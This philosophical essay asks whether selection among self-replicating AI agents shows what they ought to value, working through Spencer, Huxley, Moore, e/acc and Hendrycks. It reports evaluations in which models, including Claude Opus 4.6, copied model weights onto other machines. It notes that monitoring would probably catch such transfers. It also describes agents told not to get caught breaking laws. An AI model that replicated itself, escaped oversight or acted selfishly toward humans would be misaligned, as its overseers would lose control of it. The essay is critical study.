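# Does Competitive Selection Among Self-Replicating AI Agents Bear on What They Should Value?

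## The question and the concepts it needs

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common in a population. Darwin described it in plants and animals, but it isn't limited to living things. AI agents (programs, today usually built around a language model, that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could undergo it too, if they copied themselves and differed from one another. Some of their values would then spread and others would die out. Philosophers have disputed since the nineteenth century whether facts about evolution bear on how humans ought to live. The parallel question for AI is whether the spread of a value among agents that copy themselves is a reason to think that agents ought to hold it.

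An example with invented numbers illustrates the issue. Two lineages start with a hundred agents each. A lineage is a line of agents that descend by copying from a common ancestor and share heritable traits. Every agent earns ten units of computing time a week, and making a copy takes ten units. Agents in the first lineage spend everything on copies, so their number doubles weekly. Agents in the second spend eight units on copies and two on helping strangers who will never return the help, so their number grows by a factor of 1.8 each week. After ten weeks there are about 102,400 copiers and 35,700 helpers, and the helpers' share of the population has fallen from half to about 26%. After fifty weeks it is about 0.5%.

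The copiers have won, but the second lineage would have dwindled at exactly the same rate if it had used its two units to harass strangers instead of helping them. Anyone who concludes from the decline that the copiers have better values, or that helping was a mistake, has to explain why it counts against helping in particular. Still, a helper who learns of the decline knows that in a year almost no agent will share its concern for strangers, and that seems worth taking into account when it decides what to do now.

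### Selection and its conditions

The population geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents' contribution to future generations correlates with that of their offspring (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he also offers two formulations of his own. Lewontin stresses that the principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural.

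The scheme is general enough to cover software. Two agents may differ in their weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model turns input into output. Agents with identical weights may still differ in their prompts, the standing instructions someone has written for them, or in what they have stored in memory. Heredity holds if a copy starts with all or most of its parent's weights, prompt and memory. Reproduction differs if one variant ends up with more running copies than another, usually because it earns or receives more compute, the processor time that every copy needs. Selection doesn't depend on who does the copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gives the example of bus schedules, which don't copy themselves but which engineers often optimise with algorithms that imitate evolution. Reproduction also differs when a company launches more instances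 of whichever agent its customers prefer.

Fitness, the expected rate at which a variant leaves copies, is always relative to an environment. Lewontin reports an experiment on RNA molecules that multiply in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of an inhibitor, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Which variant selection favours can also depend on the level at which selection acts. In the mould *Aspergillus*, selection among particles inside the cell favours one mutant, while selection among whole organisms favours the normal type. A claim that selection favours V is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment and the entities among which selection acts.

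Selection and competition are different things, as Lewontin says explicitly, though people often use the words interchangeably. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster, although neither takes anything from the other. The helpers and copiers above are in the same position, since the helpers multiply every week and only their share of the population falls. If both lineages had to fit into one data centre of fixed size, the helpers would also fall in number and eventually vanish, which is why some formal versions of the theory add a limit on population size. Competition can also occur without selection. If a thousand identical agents bid for the same processors, some will get them and some won't, but the winners pass on nothing that the losers lacked.

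### How far AI systems meet the conditions

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for eleven simplified tasks, each representing a skill an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did better at obtaining money and compute than at setting up a copy and keeping it running. The institute considered success under real conditions unlikely at that point, and it had no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously.

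Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, reports a higher and more recent number. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, when instructed to replicate in a controlled network, put a working replica on another machine in 81% of attempts. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* compares this with 6% a year earlier. However, the weights that Opus copied were not its own but those of Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen models that copied themselves succeeded in between 6% and 33% of attempts. The difference matters a lot for the present question, because a Qwen agent installed by Opus has none of the weights that made Opus good at the task, and so does not extend a lineage of Opus agents.

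Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports two reservations from Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist outside the project. The researchers had planted the weaknesses that the models found, and on a company network with even moderate monitoring, someone would probably notice the hundred-gigabyte transfer needed for each new copy.

Selection needs variation as well as copying. Hintze points out that an exact copy of a weight file introduces no variation, and infers that a model that reproduces this way replicates but does not evolve. That is right for the descendants of a single file, but less clearly so for a mixed population. If several different models copy themselves exactly but at different rates, selection will change their proportions, as it does with Lewontin's two strains, until only one model is left and selection stops. Agents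 with identical weights could also still vary in their prompts and memories.

Hintze found that very small language models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, can satisfy all three conditions together. One model carried a harmless copying error and passed it to all twenty of its offspring. In a population of 100 models that competed for a fixed amount of compute, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over sixteen generations. In a variant where copying speed alone decided which models became parents, a defective type took 99 of the 100 places in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. A measure of fitness therefore has to include only copies that can themselves make copies.

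Hintze also found a result that bears more directly on values: traits that made no difference to copying drifted. One lineage carried a hundred general-knowledge facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered only 84 of the hundred questions correctly. If values behave this way, a value that neither helps nor hinders copying may fade or become dominant by chance, so its frequency is no evidence of selection.

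Hintze also had a real model, with 0.6 billion parameters, teach a newly built successor. On standard tests, the successor beat chance by about a third as much as its parent did, and Hintze judges that evolving a population of faithful copies of large models is infeasible for now. He discusses another route but did not test it: a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on material that it inherits and varies. So an argument in this field that begins "among self-replicating AI agents, selection favours…" currently rests on a conditional premise about what would happen if capable systems came to copy themselves with inherited differences.

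### What selection favours, what an agent wants, and what it ought to want

Selection favoured fast copying among the RNA molecules in the test tube, but nobody thinks the molecules wanted to copy themselves. Agents, unlike molecules, have goals, at least in the thin sense that we can predict what they do by assuming they pursue something. Hintze notes that it is unresolved whether language models are agents in any fuller sense. But an agent's goals need not match what selection favours. The copiers in the example may want copies for their own sake, or they may want to please an operator who likes to see copies, or to make some counter go up. As long as the behaviour is the same, selection doesn't favour one of these goals over another. The difference would show only when circumstances changed, for example if the operator asked the agents to stop.

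What self-replicating agents should want is a separate question. An agent that wants copies of itself above everything else might be right or wrong to do so. Showing that it is right would take an argument, and neither its success at replicating nor its desire to replicate is enough on its own.

The word "selfish" means something different in each of the three discussions, and conflating these meanings causes much confusion.

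Behavioural selfishness is acting in a way that raises one's own fitness and lowers the fitness of others, whatever the motive. Suppose an agent aims only to finish its user's translations quickly. It crowds other agents off a shared processor, and its operator, pleased with the speed, launches more copies of it and fewer of the others. The agent has behaved selfishly, even though its only motive was to serve its user. This sense of selfishness matters first for Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI agents.

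Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that an agent's only ultimate aim is its own good. It would be true of an agent that served its users patiently and honestly for years solely because satisfied users keep it running. Such an agent might never do anything behaviourally selfish.

Ethical egoism is the normative claim that each agent ought to do what best serves its own good. If ethical egoism is true, an agent with an hour of spare compute ought to give it to a flood-relief team only if giving serves the agent's own good at least as well as keeping it. Whether the claim is true does not depend on how selfishly or generously agents actually behave.

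An agent's own good is also different from its fitness. An agent that erases itself to make room for two copies does well under selection, but on most views of what is good for an agent, it does nothing for itself. An argument from fitness to egoism therefore also has to connect fitness to the agent's own good.

### From "is" to "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the difficulty in one paragraph of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He remarks that writers on morals begin with ordinary reasoning about God or human affairs, in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". The change is easy to miss, but "ought" expresses a new relation, and Hume asks for a reason why it should follow from others "which are entirely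 different from it". Later philosophers call this the is-ought gap, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from factual premises alone.

A few pages earlier, Hume describes an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys its parent. The relations are the same as in the murder of a parent (one thing produced another, which then killed it), yet nobody thinks that the sapling did wrong. Hume's target was the theory that reason discovers right and wrong in the relations between things, but the example also shows that a bare description of reproduction and displacement settles little about right and wrong. In the next section he calls the idea that virtue is whatever is natural as "unphilosophical" as any could be. If "natural" means common, he observes, then heroic virtue is as unnatural as brutality, since both are rare, as are the helpers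 at half of one per cent.

Hume's point allows facts to play a part in moral arguments. The fact that a drug stops bleeding does not by itself entail that a nurse ought to give it. The conclusion follows if we add that she ought to stop the bleeding by whatever safe means she has, and that this drug is the only one. Hume's point requires us to state that moral premise. It also applies to only one of the two projects called evolutionary ethics. Some writers use evolution to explain why creatures make the moral judgements they do, which is a purely factual project. Others use evolution to justify moral claims, so they have to get from facts to conclusions about what ought to be done.

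Arguments from selection to what AI agents should value all take roughly this form:

1. Value V spreads under selection, in a certain population and environment.
2. A bridge premise: some further claim that connects spreading under selection with what agents ought to value.
3. So agents in that population ought to hold V.

The second line is often missing. Hintze closes his paper with a note to AI readers in which he asks them not to make themselves evolve. His grounds are that evolving replicators become a species of their own, that species compete for resources, and that a lineage descended from such a reader would after enough generations "no longer be you". These are factual claims or predictions. For a reason against evolving to come out of them, it has to be true as well that an AI system ought not to bring a competitor to humanity into the world, or that it has reason to care whether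 its descendants resemble it. Both are plausible enough, but neither is a finding about replicators. (Hintze's conclusion also runs the other way from the pattern above, since he cites the effects of selection as a reason to stay out of it.)

Bridge premises come in four main kinds. Applied to the copiers and the helpers, they are:

- Selection defines the good: "better" just means "favoured by selection", so the copiers' values are the better ones. Herbert Spencer came close to this, and G. E. Moore's open-question argument is the standard objection.
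- Selection supplies an agent's reasons: it gave the copier its nature or its desires, and what the copier has reason to do depends on these.
- Selection gives evidence for or against a value: its success may show that the value is sound, or it may show that agents would hold it whether it was sound or not.
- Selection limits what can be achieved: if the helpers' values cannot last, that bears on what it makes sense for them to try.

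The last two kinds don't always establish line 3 as written. Evidence against a value supports the conclusion that V's spread is a reason for agents to trust it less. A limit on what can be achieved supports advice about means, but leaves open whether it would be a loss if the helpers disappeared.

The usual objection to a bridge premise is that it is false, but a true one can also fail, by making the first line irrelevant to the conclusion. Suppose someone proposes that agents ought to hold whatever values do most for the people affected by them. That may well be true, but then the case for any value rests on what it does for people, and the helpers would have exactly as good a claim if they were the ones taking over.

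## Spencer's claim that evolution shows what is good

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", spent most of his working life on a single system covering biology, psychology, sociology and ethics, and he regarded the earlier parts as preparation for the ethics. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he looked for a scientific basis for right and wrong because he thought that moral rules were losing their religious authority and that nobody had a replacement ready. He therefore meant his evolutionary ethics to justify moral claims as well as explain why people make them.

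### From more life to more pleasure

Spencer defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, a definition that covers animals as well as people, and he ranks it by how well it sustains life. Microscopic creatures rank lowest, swimming at random until they hit food or a predator. A cod does better, but it must still lay a million eggs for two of its young to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food at a distance, cools itself in rivers, warns its herd of danger and lives far longer. Spencer multiplies the length of a life by its "breadth", roughly the amount of activity in it at any one time, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing much less. He calls conduct that yields more life in this sense "more evolved".

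Spencer ranks the elephant far above the cod, even though the two can be equally fit. If two of a cod's million eggs grow up to breed, the parents have replaced themselves, and a pair of elephants with two surviving calves has done the same.

Spencer also counts rearing young and dealing with neighbours as conduct, and here his ranking is even further from anything biologists observe. A hawk can feed its brood only by killing small birds. Spencer says conduct remains imperfectly evolved as long as one creature's success requires another's failure, because a different arrangement would let both live fully and so contain more life in total. He concludes that conduct can reach its limit only in permanently peaceful societies, and that it rises higher still where people help one another. He reaches this conclusion by asking which arrangement would contain the most life, but hawks have shown no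 tendency to stop killing small birds, and selection among individuals doesn't maximise the total amount of life.

Spencer takes up the word "good" in the third chapter, *Good and Bad Conduct*. He observes that we call things good when they serve their ends well, as when a knife cuts or a jump clears the bar. He finds the same usage in moral talk. We blame a man for crossing the street among rushing vehicles, for failing to feed his children, and above all for injuring or defrauding other people. In each case we condemn conduct that serves life badly, whether the man's own life, his children's or his neighbours'. Spencer concludes that good conduct is the more evolved conduct, and that the best conduct serves all three ends together.

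If the argument stopped there, "good" would simply mean "more evolved". Spencer doesn't stop, because he notices that the judgements take for granted that life is worth having. Someone who thought life a misfortune would have to praise whatever shortened it. Pessimists and optimists agree on the test, he argues, since both ask whether life brings more pleasure than pain. He also tries reversing the facts. If gashes and bruises felt pleasant and left the victim better able to work, would we still condemn assault? *Good and Bad Conduct* concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable". The whole argument then goes like this:

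1. More evolved conduct produces more life.
2. Life, on the whole, brings more pleasure than pain.
3. Whatever brings a surplus of pleasure is good.
4. So more evolved conduct is better.

The third line is the bridge premise, and it does not mention evolution. Spencer is a hedonist (he holds that pleasure is what makes things good) who uses evolution as a guide to what brings pleasure.

Spencer gives an evolutionary argument for trusting pleasure as a guide. Creatures that enjoyed what injured them and avoided what kept them alive would soon die out, so the survivors must be creatures for which pleasure, on average, goes with life-sustaining acts. He explains exceptions such as drunkards and gamblers by a change of conditions. Human feelings suited a life of hunting and raiding, he argues, and have not yet adapted to towns and trade.

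The argument is good, but it does not fully support the second line. It helps predict which acts will feel pleasant, but not how much pleasure there will be in total. A species could survive very well if hunger and fear drove its members and they felt only brief relief at each meal. The argument also assumes that the creatures can feel. If the copiers in the earlier example feel nothing, then on Spencer's own principles their success adds no value to the world, however fast they multiply, except through its effects on beings that do feel.

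### Was Spencer an advocate of the strong?

Many readers know Spencer only for wanting society to imitate the struggle for existence. *Jungle versus Garden*, a page in Clark University's online collection on T. H. Huxley, gives a typical account of his argument, which is that because no government interferes with competition among living things, none should interfere with competition among people.

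Parts of the book fit this picture. Spencer says that a creature must live before it can act, and that egoism therefore comes before altruism. He says that life has progressed because the better adapted keep the benefits of their superiority and the worse adapted suffer from their inferiority, and that any arrangement that largely prevents this is opposed to "the reaching of a higher life". He also complains about indiscriminate charity and ranks the peoples he calls savage below Europeans on his scale of conduct.

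In the next chapter, Spencer argues that altruism has been no less essential than egoism from the dawn of life, since without parents' sacrifices there would be no offspring. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because he counts as altruism even what a parent unconsciously gives up for its offspring. He still objects to altruism as a complete rule of life. If everyone lived only for others, everyone would have to be selfless enough to give up every benefit and selfish enough to accept what others gave up. He wants a compromise in which people mostly look after their own happiness, within limits set by the claims of others.

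One of Spencer's arguments for limiting altruism closely matches the case of the dwindling helpers. He observes that people who sacrifice too much often die young, never marry or have sickly children, so the most altruistic leave few descendants like themselves. Spencer regrets this result because it prevents a "desirable mitigation of egoism" in the average person, whereas a crude believer in the survival of the fittest would conclude that altruism is a defect. He has already decided that less egoism would be better, and he uses the facts about selection to advise on how to achieve it.

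Spencer expects the conflict between serving oneself and serving others to disappear. Parents already enjoy caring for their children, so the same act benefits both. He thinks sympathy could do the same among citizens. Sympathy lets us share other people's pains as well as their pleasures, and a faculty that brings more pain than pleasure stops growing, so people in a violent and miserable society become callous. As misery declines, sympathy brings more pleasure than pain and grows stronger, which reduces misery further. He predicts that people will eventually help others spontaneously, thinking only of the other person's pleasure, much as a miser thinks of the money and not of the delight it gives him. Large sacrifices will be rare, because few people will need them and the potential beneficiaries, also being sympathetic, will refuse them.

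This is a prediction about human beings, and it rests partly on a mistake. Spencer believed that children inherit faculties their parents have strengthened through exercise, but biologists no longer accept that adaptations arise this way. Software agents might fit this assumption better than people do, since a copy can begin with everything its parent has learned. But Spencer also says that sympathy cannot develop far while a population keeps pressing on its means of subsistence, and he relied on human fertility falling as minds developed to ease that pressure. Agents that turn every spare unit of computing time into copies would press on their means of subsistence permanently, so on his account their sympathy would stay weak.

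### Huxley's colder world

Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who had done most to defend Darwin in public, answered the whole tradition in a lecture at Oxford in May 1893, where he denied that biology could supply a morality. Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), wrote that this conclusion, coming from Huxley, had the air of a recantation, though Huxley had not changed his mind about biology.

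In *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley accepts that moral feelings have evolved, but adds that immoral feelings have too. The thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution may explain how both kinds of feeling arose, but it gives us no better reason than we had before to prefer one to the other. He suggests that writers who advertise an "ethics of evolution" usually offer an "evolution of ethics", which explains moral claims rather than justifying them.

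Huxley's other argument is that "fittest" sounds like "best", but what is fittest in nature depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he says, plants might become more and more stunted until only lichens, diatoms and other microscopic organisms survived, and these would then be the fittest. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only creatures of the tropical jungle. The RNA molecules described earlier are a laboratory example, since a mutant had an advantage only when an inhibitor was present. Similarly, if computing time became ten times more expensive, a crude AI agent that needed little of it to copy itself might displace a capable and considerate one. It would be strange to say that consideration had stopped being good because the price of computing had changed.

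Huxley's example refutes the view that whatever survives is good. Spencer could agree that the lichens would be fittest and still deny that they would be best, since a lichen has little life by his measure and presumably no pleasure. But the example does refute his confidence that evolution will go on producing fuller and happier lives.

Huxley also claims that social progress depends on combating the cosmic process. He goes too far when he says that virtue is "in all respects" opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence. A mother who feeds her young helps another creature and also leaves more descendants, and Spencer had collected many such cases. Critics could also say, with some justice, that the human capacity for co-operation came out of the same process that it is supposed to combat. But Huxley needs only some cases where what is right differs from what spreads, and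 there are plenty.

Huxley doesn't explain where the standard of right comes from. He takes it as agreed that we have a duty to reduce evil and help our kind. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces*, published a week after the lecture, sided with him against imitating nature but complained that he had not made his ethical assumptions fully intelligible. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't damage his negative point, because he can show that evolution is a bad standard without offering another.

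### Moore's open question

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore also attacked Spencer's claim. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he argued that nobody can define "good" in terms of natural facts. If "good" meant "pleasant", for example, asking whether something pleasant is good would be the same as asking whether something pleasant is pleasant, and anyone who understood the words would know the answer. Yet people who know that revenge is pleasant still wonder whether it is good. Moore thought the same test would defeat every definition of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of the argument against Spencer in passing, and that philosophers still disagree on whether Moore's argument is a foundation for ethics or a crude fallacy.

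Applied to selection, the question is whether a value that spreads among copying agents is good. Someone could know every growth rate in the example of the copiers and the helpers, understand all the words in the question, and still not know how to answer it. If "good" meant "favoured by selection", that knowledge would be enough to answer it.

Moore examines Spencer at length in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his book. He calls an ethical theory evolutionistic if it holds that we ought to develop in a certain direction because we are already developing that way. Spencer seems to commit himself to this view at the end of his own second chapter. After arguing that peaceful, co-operative conduct is more evolved, he says that it therefore gains "ethical sanction". Moore replies that being more evolved is not the same as being better, and that Spencer has left out the step from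 one to the other.

Moore then concedes that Spencer's main view is different. Spencer's third chapter makes pleasure the test, so no conduct is better merely because it is more evolved, and degree of evolution can at most be a sign of which conduct brings more pleasure. But Moore finds a gap in this view too. Even if life is worth living on the whole, more life doesn't always mean more pleasure. If a hundred agents each have one unit more pleasure than pain over their lives, and twenty agents each have ten units more, the smaller population has less life, other things equal, but twice the surplus of pleasure. A consistent hedonist has to prefer the smaller population. If Spencer prefers the larger one, he values quantity of life for its own sake and needs to argue for that. The same problem arises for a lineage that fills every available machine with barely worthwhile lives.

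### Could good be like water?

The open-question argument has a well-known weakness. In 1700, a competent English speaker who had the chemistry explained to them could have asked whether water was H2O. The question would have been open even though water was H2O. Philosophers call this an a posteriori identity, one that people can learn only from experience. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made such cases famous in the 1970s, and in the 1980s Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink used the model to defend naturalism in ethics. On their view, moral properties may be natural properties even though reflecting on the word "good" will not reveal which ones.

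The reply shows that Moore's argument can't prove his stronger conclusion, that goodness is something other than success under selection. An open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but expressions with different meanings can still refer to the same property.

The reply doesn't show that they are the same. People could recognise water without any chemistry, and chemists then found that it consists of H2O, which also explained how it behaves. To establish a similar identity here, someone would have to start with values that we already have reason to call good, and find that these are the ones that spread under selection. The evidence already looks bad, since philanthropy and theft have both evolved. Concern for strangers dwindles in one environment and might spread in another. In one of Hintze's experiments, selection favoured a defective type, and the population died out.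 A defender can tighten the definition to exclude such cases, for example by counting only long-run success in suitable environments. But it is hard to see how to decide which environments are suitable without relying on a prior judgement of what is good.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a more general difficulty in the early 1990s. They imagined a planet whose inhabitants use moral words much as we do, except that a different natural property governs their use. If "good", like "water", simply referred to whatever governs its use, the inhabitants would be talking about a different subject and could not disagree with us. Yet they seem to disagree with us. Suppose a population of copying agents came to apply "good" to whatever speeds replication, and used the word to guide action and justify praise and blame. If such an agent said it was good to dismantle a hospital for its processors,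 we would think the agent was mistaken, not just that it was using the word for something else. Naturalists have replies, and some deny that this intuition is reliable, but the case at least shows that "good" has a practical role that "water" lacks.

If the identity held, it would be the strongest possible kind of bridge premise. Defending it would also require evidence beyond the facts about which values spread.

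### Prior's tea-drinkers

In *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960), the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior pointed out that the is-ought gap does not hold as a rule of formal logic. From "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because any statement P entails "P or Q", whatever Q is.

Prior had an answer for anyone who denies that such a mixed conclusion is moral. If it isn't moral, we can use it as a premise together with "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and the two entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which certainly is moral. So however we classify the mixed statement, some argument gets from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. In another of his examples, which doesn't use "or", the premise that undertakers are church officers entails that undertakers ought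 to do whatever all church officers ought to do.

These inferences do not help anyone who wants to draw values from selection. We can validly argue that copying spreads among these agents, so either copying spreads among them or they ought to value copying. But to conclude that they ought to value copying, we would have to add that copying does not spread, which contradicts the premise. The undertaker pattern gives "copiers are agents, so copiers ought to do whatever all agents ought to do", but a copier can't learn what to do from this until it knows what all agents ought to do.

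Charles Pigden argued in 1989 that we can replace the moral term in Prior's valid inferences with any other term of the same grammatical type and the inferences remain valid. For example, we could replace "ought to value copying" with "ought to despise copying", so an argument of this kind can't support one value over its opposite. Prior showed that Hume's principle must be stated more carefully to exclude these replaceable uses of "ought", but an argument meant to recommend something in particular still needs a bridge premise.

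### Richards and Gewirth

In 1986 the historian of science Robert Richards published *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* in *Biology and Philosophy*. He thought a Darwinian theory could meet the objections above. The factual part of his theory is that selection among families and communities has made human beings altruistic, with an innate disposition to act for the good of their community. He meant that their motives are truly altruistic, with no hidden calculation of advantage. He justifies acting on this disposition roughly as follows. Evolution has formed human beings to act for the community good. Acting for the community good is what we mean by acting morally. So human beings, whom evolution has made moral, ought to act for the community good.

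He explained how "ought" gets into the conclusion by pointing to other cases where it follows from facts about causes. When lightning has flashed nearby, we say that thunder ought to follow. In the same way, he argued, a creature with the right evolved constitution ought to act altruistically. He added that the justification of any moral theory has to stop somewhere, and that philosophers defending their first principles also end up appealing to facts about what reasonable people accept.

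The moral philosopher Alan Gewirth replied in the same volume of the journal, in *The Problem of Specificity in Evolutionary Ethics*. He argued that when we say thunder "ought" to come, we are expressing an expectation. If no thunder comes, we revise our beliefs about the storm and blame nobody. A moral "ought", however, applies with full force even to people who will probably ignore it. Gewirth also objected that the evolutionary premises are too unspecific to yield a definite duty. Evolution has produced hostility as well as altruism, and "community good" doesn't specify which community counts or what its good consists in, so a government that persecutes a minority can claim to be serving the nation.

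Richards can answer that hostility evolved but isn't what we mean by morality. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the meaning of "moral" rather than on evolution. If morality requires acting for the community good, it required this before anyone knew how altruism evolved, and it would require it even of creatures that had never evolved altruism. His point about first principles is harder to dismiss, because justification has to end somewhere. But a defender of the copiers could use the same point equally well. If selection had formed a population to copy, every judge in it would accept copying, and "ought" in the thunder sense would mean only that we should expect more copies.

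### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 a group of mostly pseudonymous writers started a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared that July under the names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. (*Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.) Drawing on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about the origin of life, *Notes* describes a tendency of matter to organise itself into forms that are better at capturing and using energy, and treats life, intelligence, markets and technology as successive products of that tendency. It urges readers to support this process and speed it up. It gives biological life no special status, so in its view the process would continue if intelligence continued in machines.

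Its bridge premise is that we ought to promote the direction in which the process is already going. This is almost exactly what Moore called evolutionistic ethics, with thermodynamics added as the basis for the biology, and his question still applies. Civilisations may tend to capture more energy, but is it good that they do? An oil-well fire also converts a great deal of energy, and that does not make it good. The founding texts avoid implying otherwise by including intelligence, consciousness and usefulness as well as energy. That is sensible, but Spencer made the same move. If consciousness is what matters, the process is worth promoting only where it leads to more or better consciousness, and someone has to check whether it does.

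It is also hard to justify asking people to side with a tendency. If nothing can stop it, their support is unnecessary. If they can slow or redirect it, they can't tell from its existence whether they should. They are then in the position Huxley described, where they still have to decide how to respond to the process.

The movement's indifference to substrate is easier to defend. Many philosophers hold that suffering matters equally whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. But that is a moral view about minds, and it would be just as plausible if evolution had never produced any. It also gives us no reason to favour agents merely because they are winning, and if the helpers can feel and the copiers cannot, it is a reason to favour the helpers.

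### Evolved and constructed agents

A LessWrong post, *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, is more modest about what evolution can justify and more specific about AI. It has little in common with Huxley's lecture apart from the title. It begins by arguing that goals must arise in biology, which lies between physics and chemistry, which describe no goals, and psychology, which is full of them. Selection produces organisms that act as if they had purposes, because those that pursue food and safety leave more descendants. In social animals it also produces some instinct for fairness, because group members are hostile to those who cheat them.

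The author admits that this leaves out the sense of "ought" that carries moral authority, and chooses to do without it. The remaining sense is the one an engineer uses in saying that a bridge ought to have beams of a certain strength, meaning that otherwise it will fall down. This concession removes any direct conflict with Hume, but it also limits what can follow, because an engineer's "ought" depends on somebody wanting the bridge to stand.

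The LessWrong post then divides agents into two types. Evolved agents care about their relatives and their own survival, and their purpose is to maximise their fitness. If such an agent is sapient (roughly, intelligent in the way humans are), we should probably treat it as a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, where practical. Constructed agents take their purpose from whoever made them. A well-designed one cares about its own welfare only as a means of helping its creators, so it won't want to be a moral patient, and the author thinks we should not treat it as one. The post concludes that the two types differ dramatically in ethical status.

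The bridge premise is that the process which produced an agent fixes its purpose, and that this purpose in turn settles how its interests should count. Of the four kinds described earlier, this is closest to the claim that selection supplies an agent's reasons. Both halves are open to objection. As the post itself notes, evolved creatures carry out the behaviours that selection gave them, and those behaviours no longer match fitness exactly. A woman who chooses to have no children isn't failing at a purpose of hers. Selection explains why she has the desires she has, and she need not adopt its results as her aim. (Philippa Foot's theory of natural norms gives function a more careful role in evaluating living things.)

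The second half is hard to defend when agents with different origins have the same character. According to the post, we need not count a constructed agent's interests because it doesn't want us to. That reason depends on the agent's present desires, and its history matters only because it usually predicts them. Two AI agents could have identical weights and memories even if one came from a thousand generations of selection and the other was written this morning by an engineer who happened to choose the same numbers. They would want the same things and suffer the same harms, if they can suffer at all, and it is hard to believe that only one of them deserves consideration. Breeding also blurs the line between evolved and constructed agents. Humans have shaped dogs, but not wolves, for their own purposes, yet few people think that a dog's pain counts for less.

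Self-replicating AI agents are the hardest case for the scheme, because they could belong to both types. The LessWrong post assumes that Darwinian evolution doesn't operate on constructed agents. That is true of a model that a company trains, runs and deletes, but not of a lineage that begins with a constructed model and comes under selection as it copies itself. The first member's purpose would be to serve its creators, but after enough selection, its descendants would have the traits by which the post identifies evolved agents, including concern for their own survival. The post doesn't specify the generation at which one purpose replaces the other, and since the change would probably be gradual, any choice would be arbitrary.

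If we accept the scheme anyway, sapient agents that had evolved would have a claim to moral consideration that their constructed ancestors lacked, and their makers would have created that claim by letting them evolve. Their interests could then conflict with human interests in a way that a selfless agent's could not. This gives developers a reason to prevent such evolution. If such agents already existed, it would be a reason to consider their interests along with everyone else's, but it would not show that they ought to value replication. In the only sense of "ought" that the post retains, they ought to copy themselves if they want their lineage to grow. A descendant that had come to care more about something else would have no reason on that basis to go back to copying.

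## Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects evolution among AI agents to have bad results, unlike Spencer and the founders of effective accelerationism, who expected evolution to have good ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between states will spread agents that behave selfishly towards humans, even if many developers want the opposite. His is the best-known account of what selection favours among AI agents, and anyone who wants to draw conclusions from that selection needs such an account.

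### The argument step by step

Hendrycks argues that competition could make AI agents less benevolent than their developers, even though developers decide what the agents are like. He thinks it very unlikely that one careful laboratory will shape the character of nearly every advanced agent by discovering how to build human-level AI and selling it cheaply, because many organisations will build agents and adapt them to different jobs. Suppose most firms tell their agents never to break the law, and a few tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The agents with the looser rule may seldom break the law, but they can do so when it is profitable, as it occasionally is. Their firms grow, and rivals copy their agents. After many rounds the looser rule is common, though hardly anyone intended this.

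The argument has roughly this form:

1. AI agents will differ from one another, resemble earlier agents and spread at different rates, so they will meet Lewontin's conditions for selection.
2. Competition will make this selection strong enough to outweigh much of what developers do for safety.
3. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and favours altruism only in special circumstances.
4. Those circumstances will not hold between AI agents and human beings.
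5. So the most influential AI agents will tend to behave selfishly towards human beings.

Hendrycks argues that agents can meet Lewontin's conditions without copying themselves. Each generation only has to resemble the one before, which happens whenever a company adapts an old agent or reuses the data and methods that worked last time. His appendix finds the same conditions in car designs, legal systems and musical genres. None of these threatens to displace humanity, so his case that AI agents are dangerous must depend on the rest of his argument.

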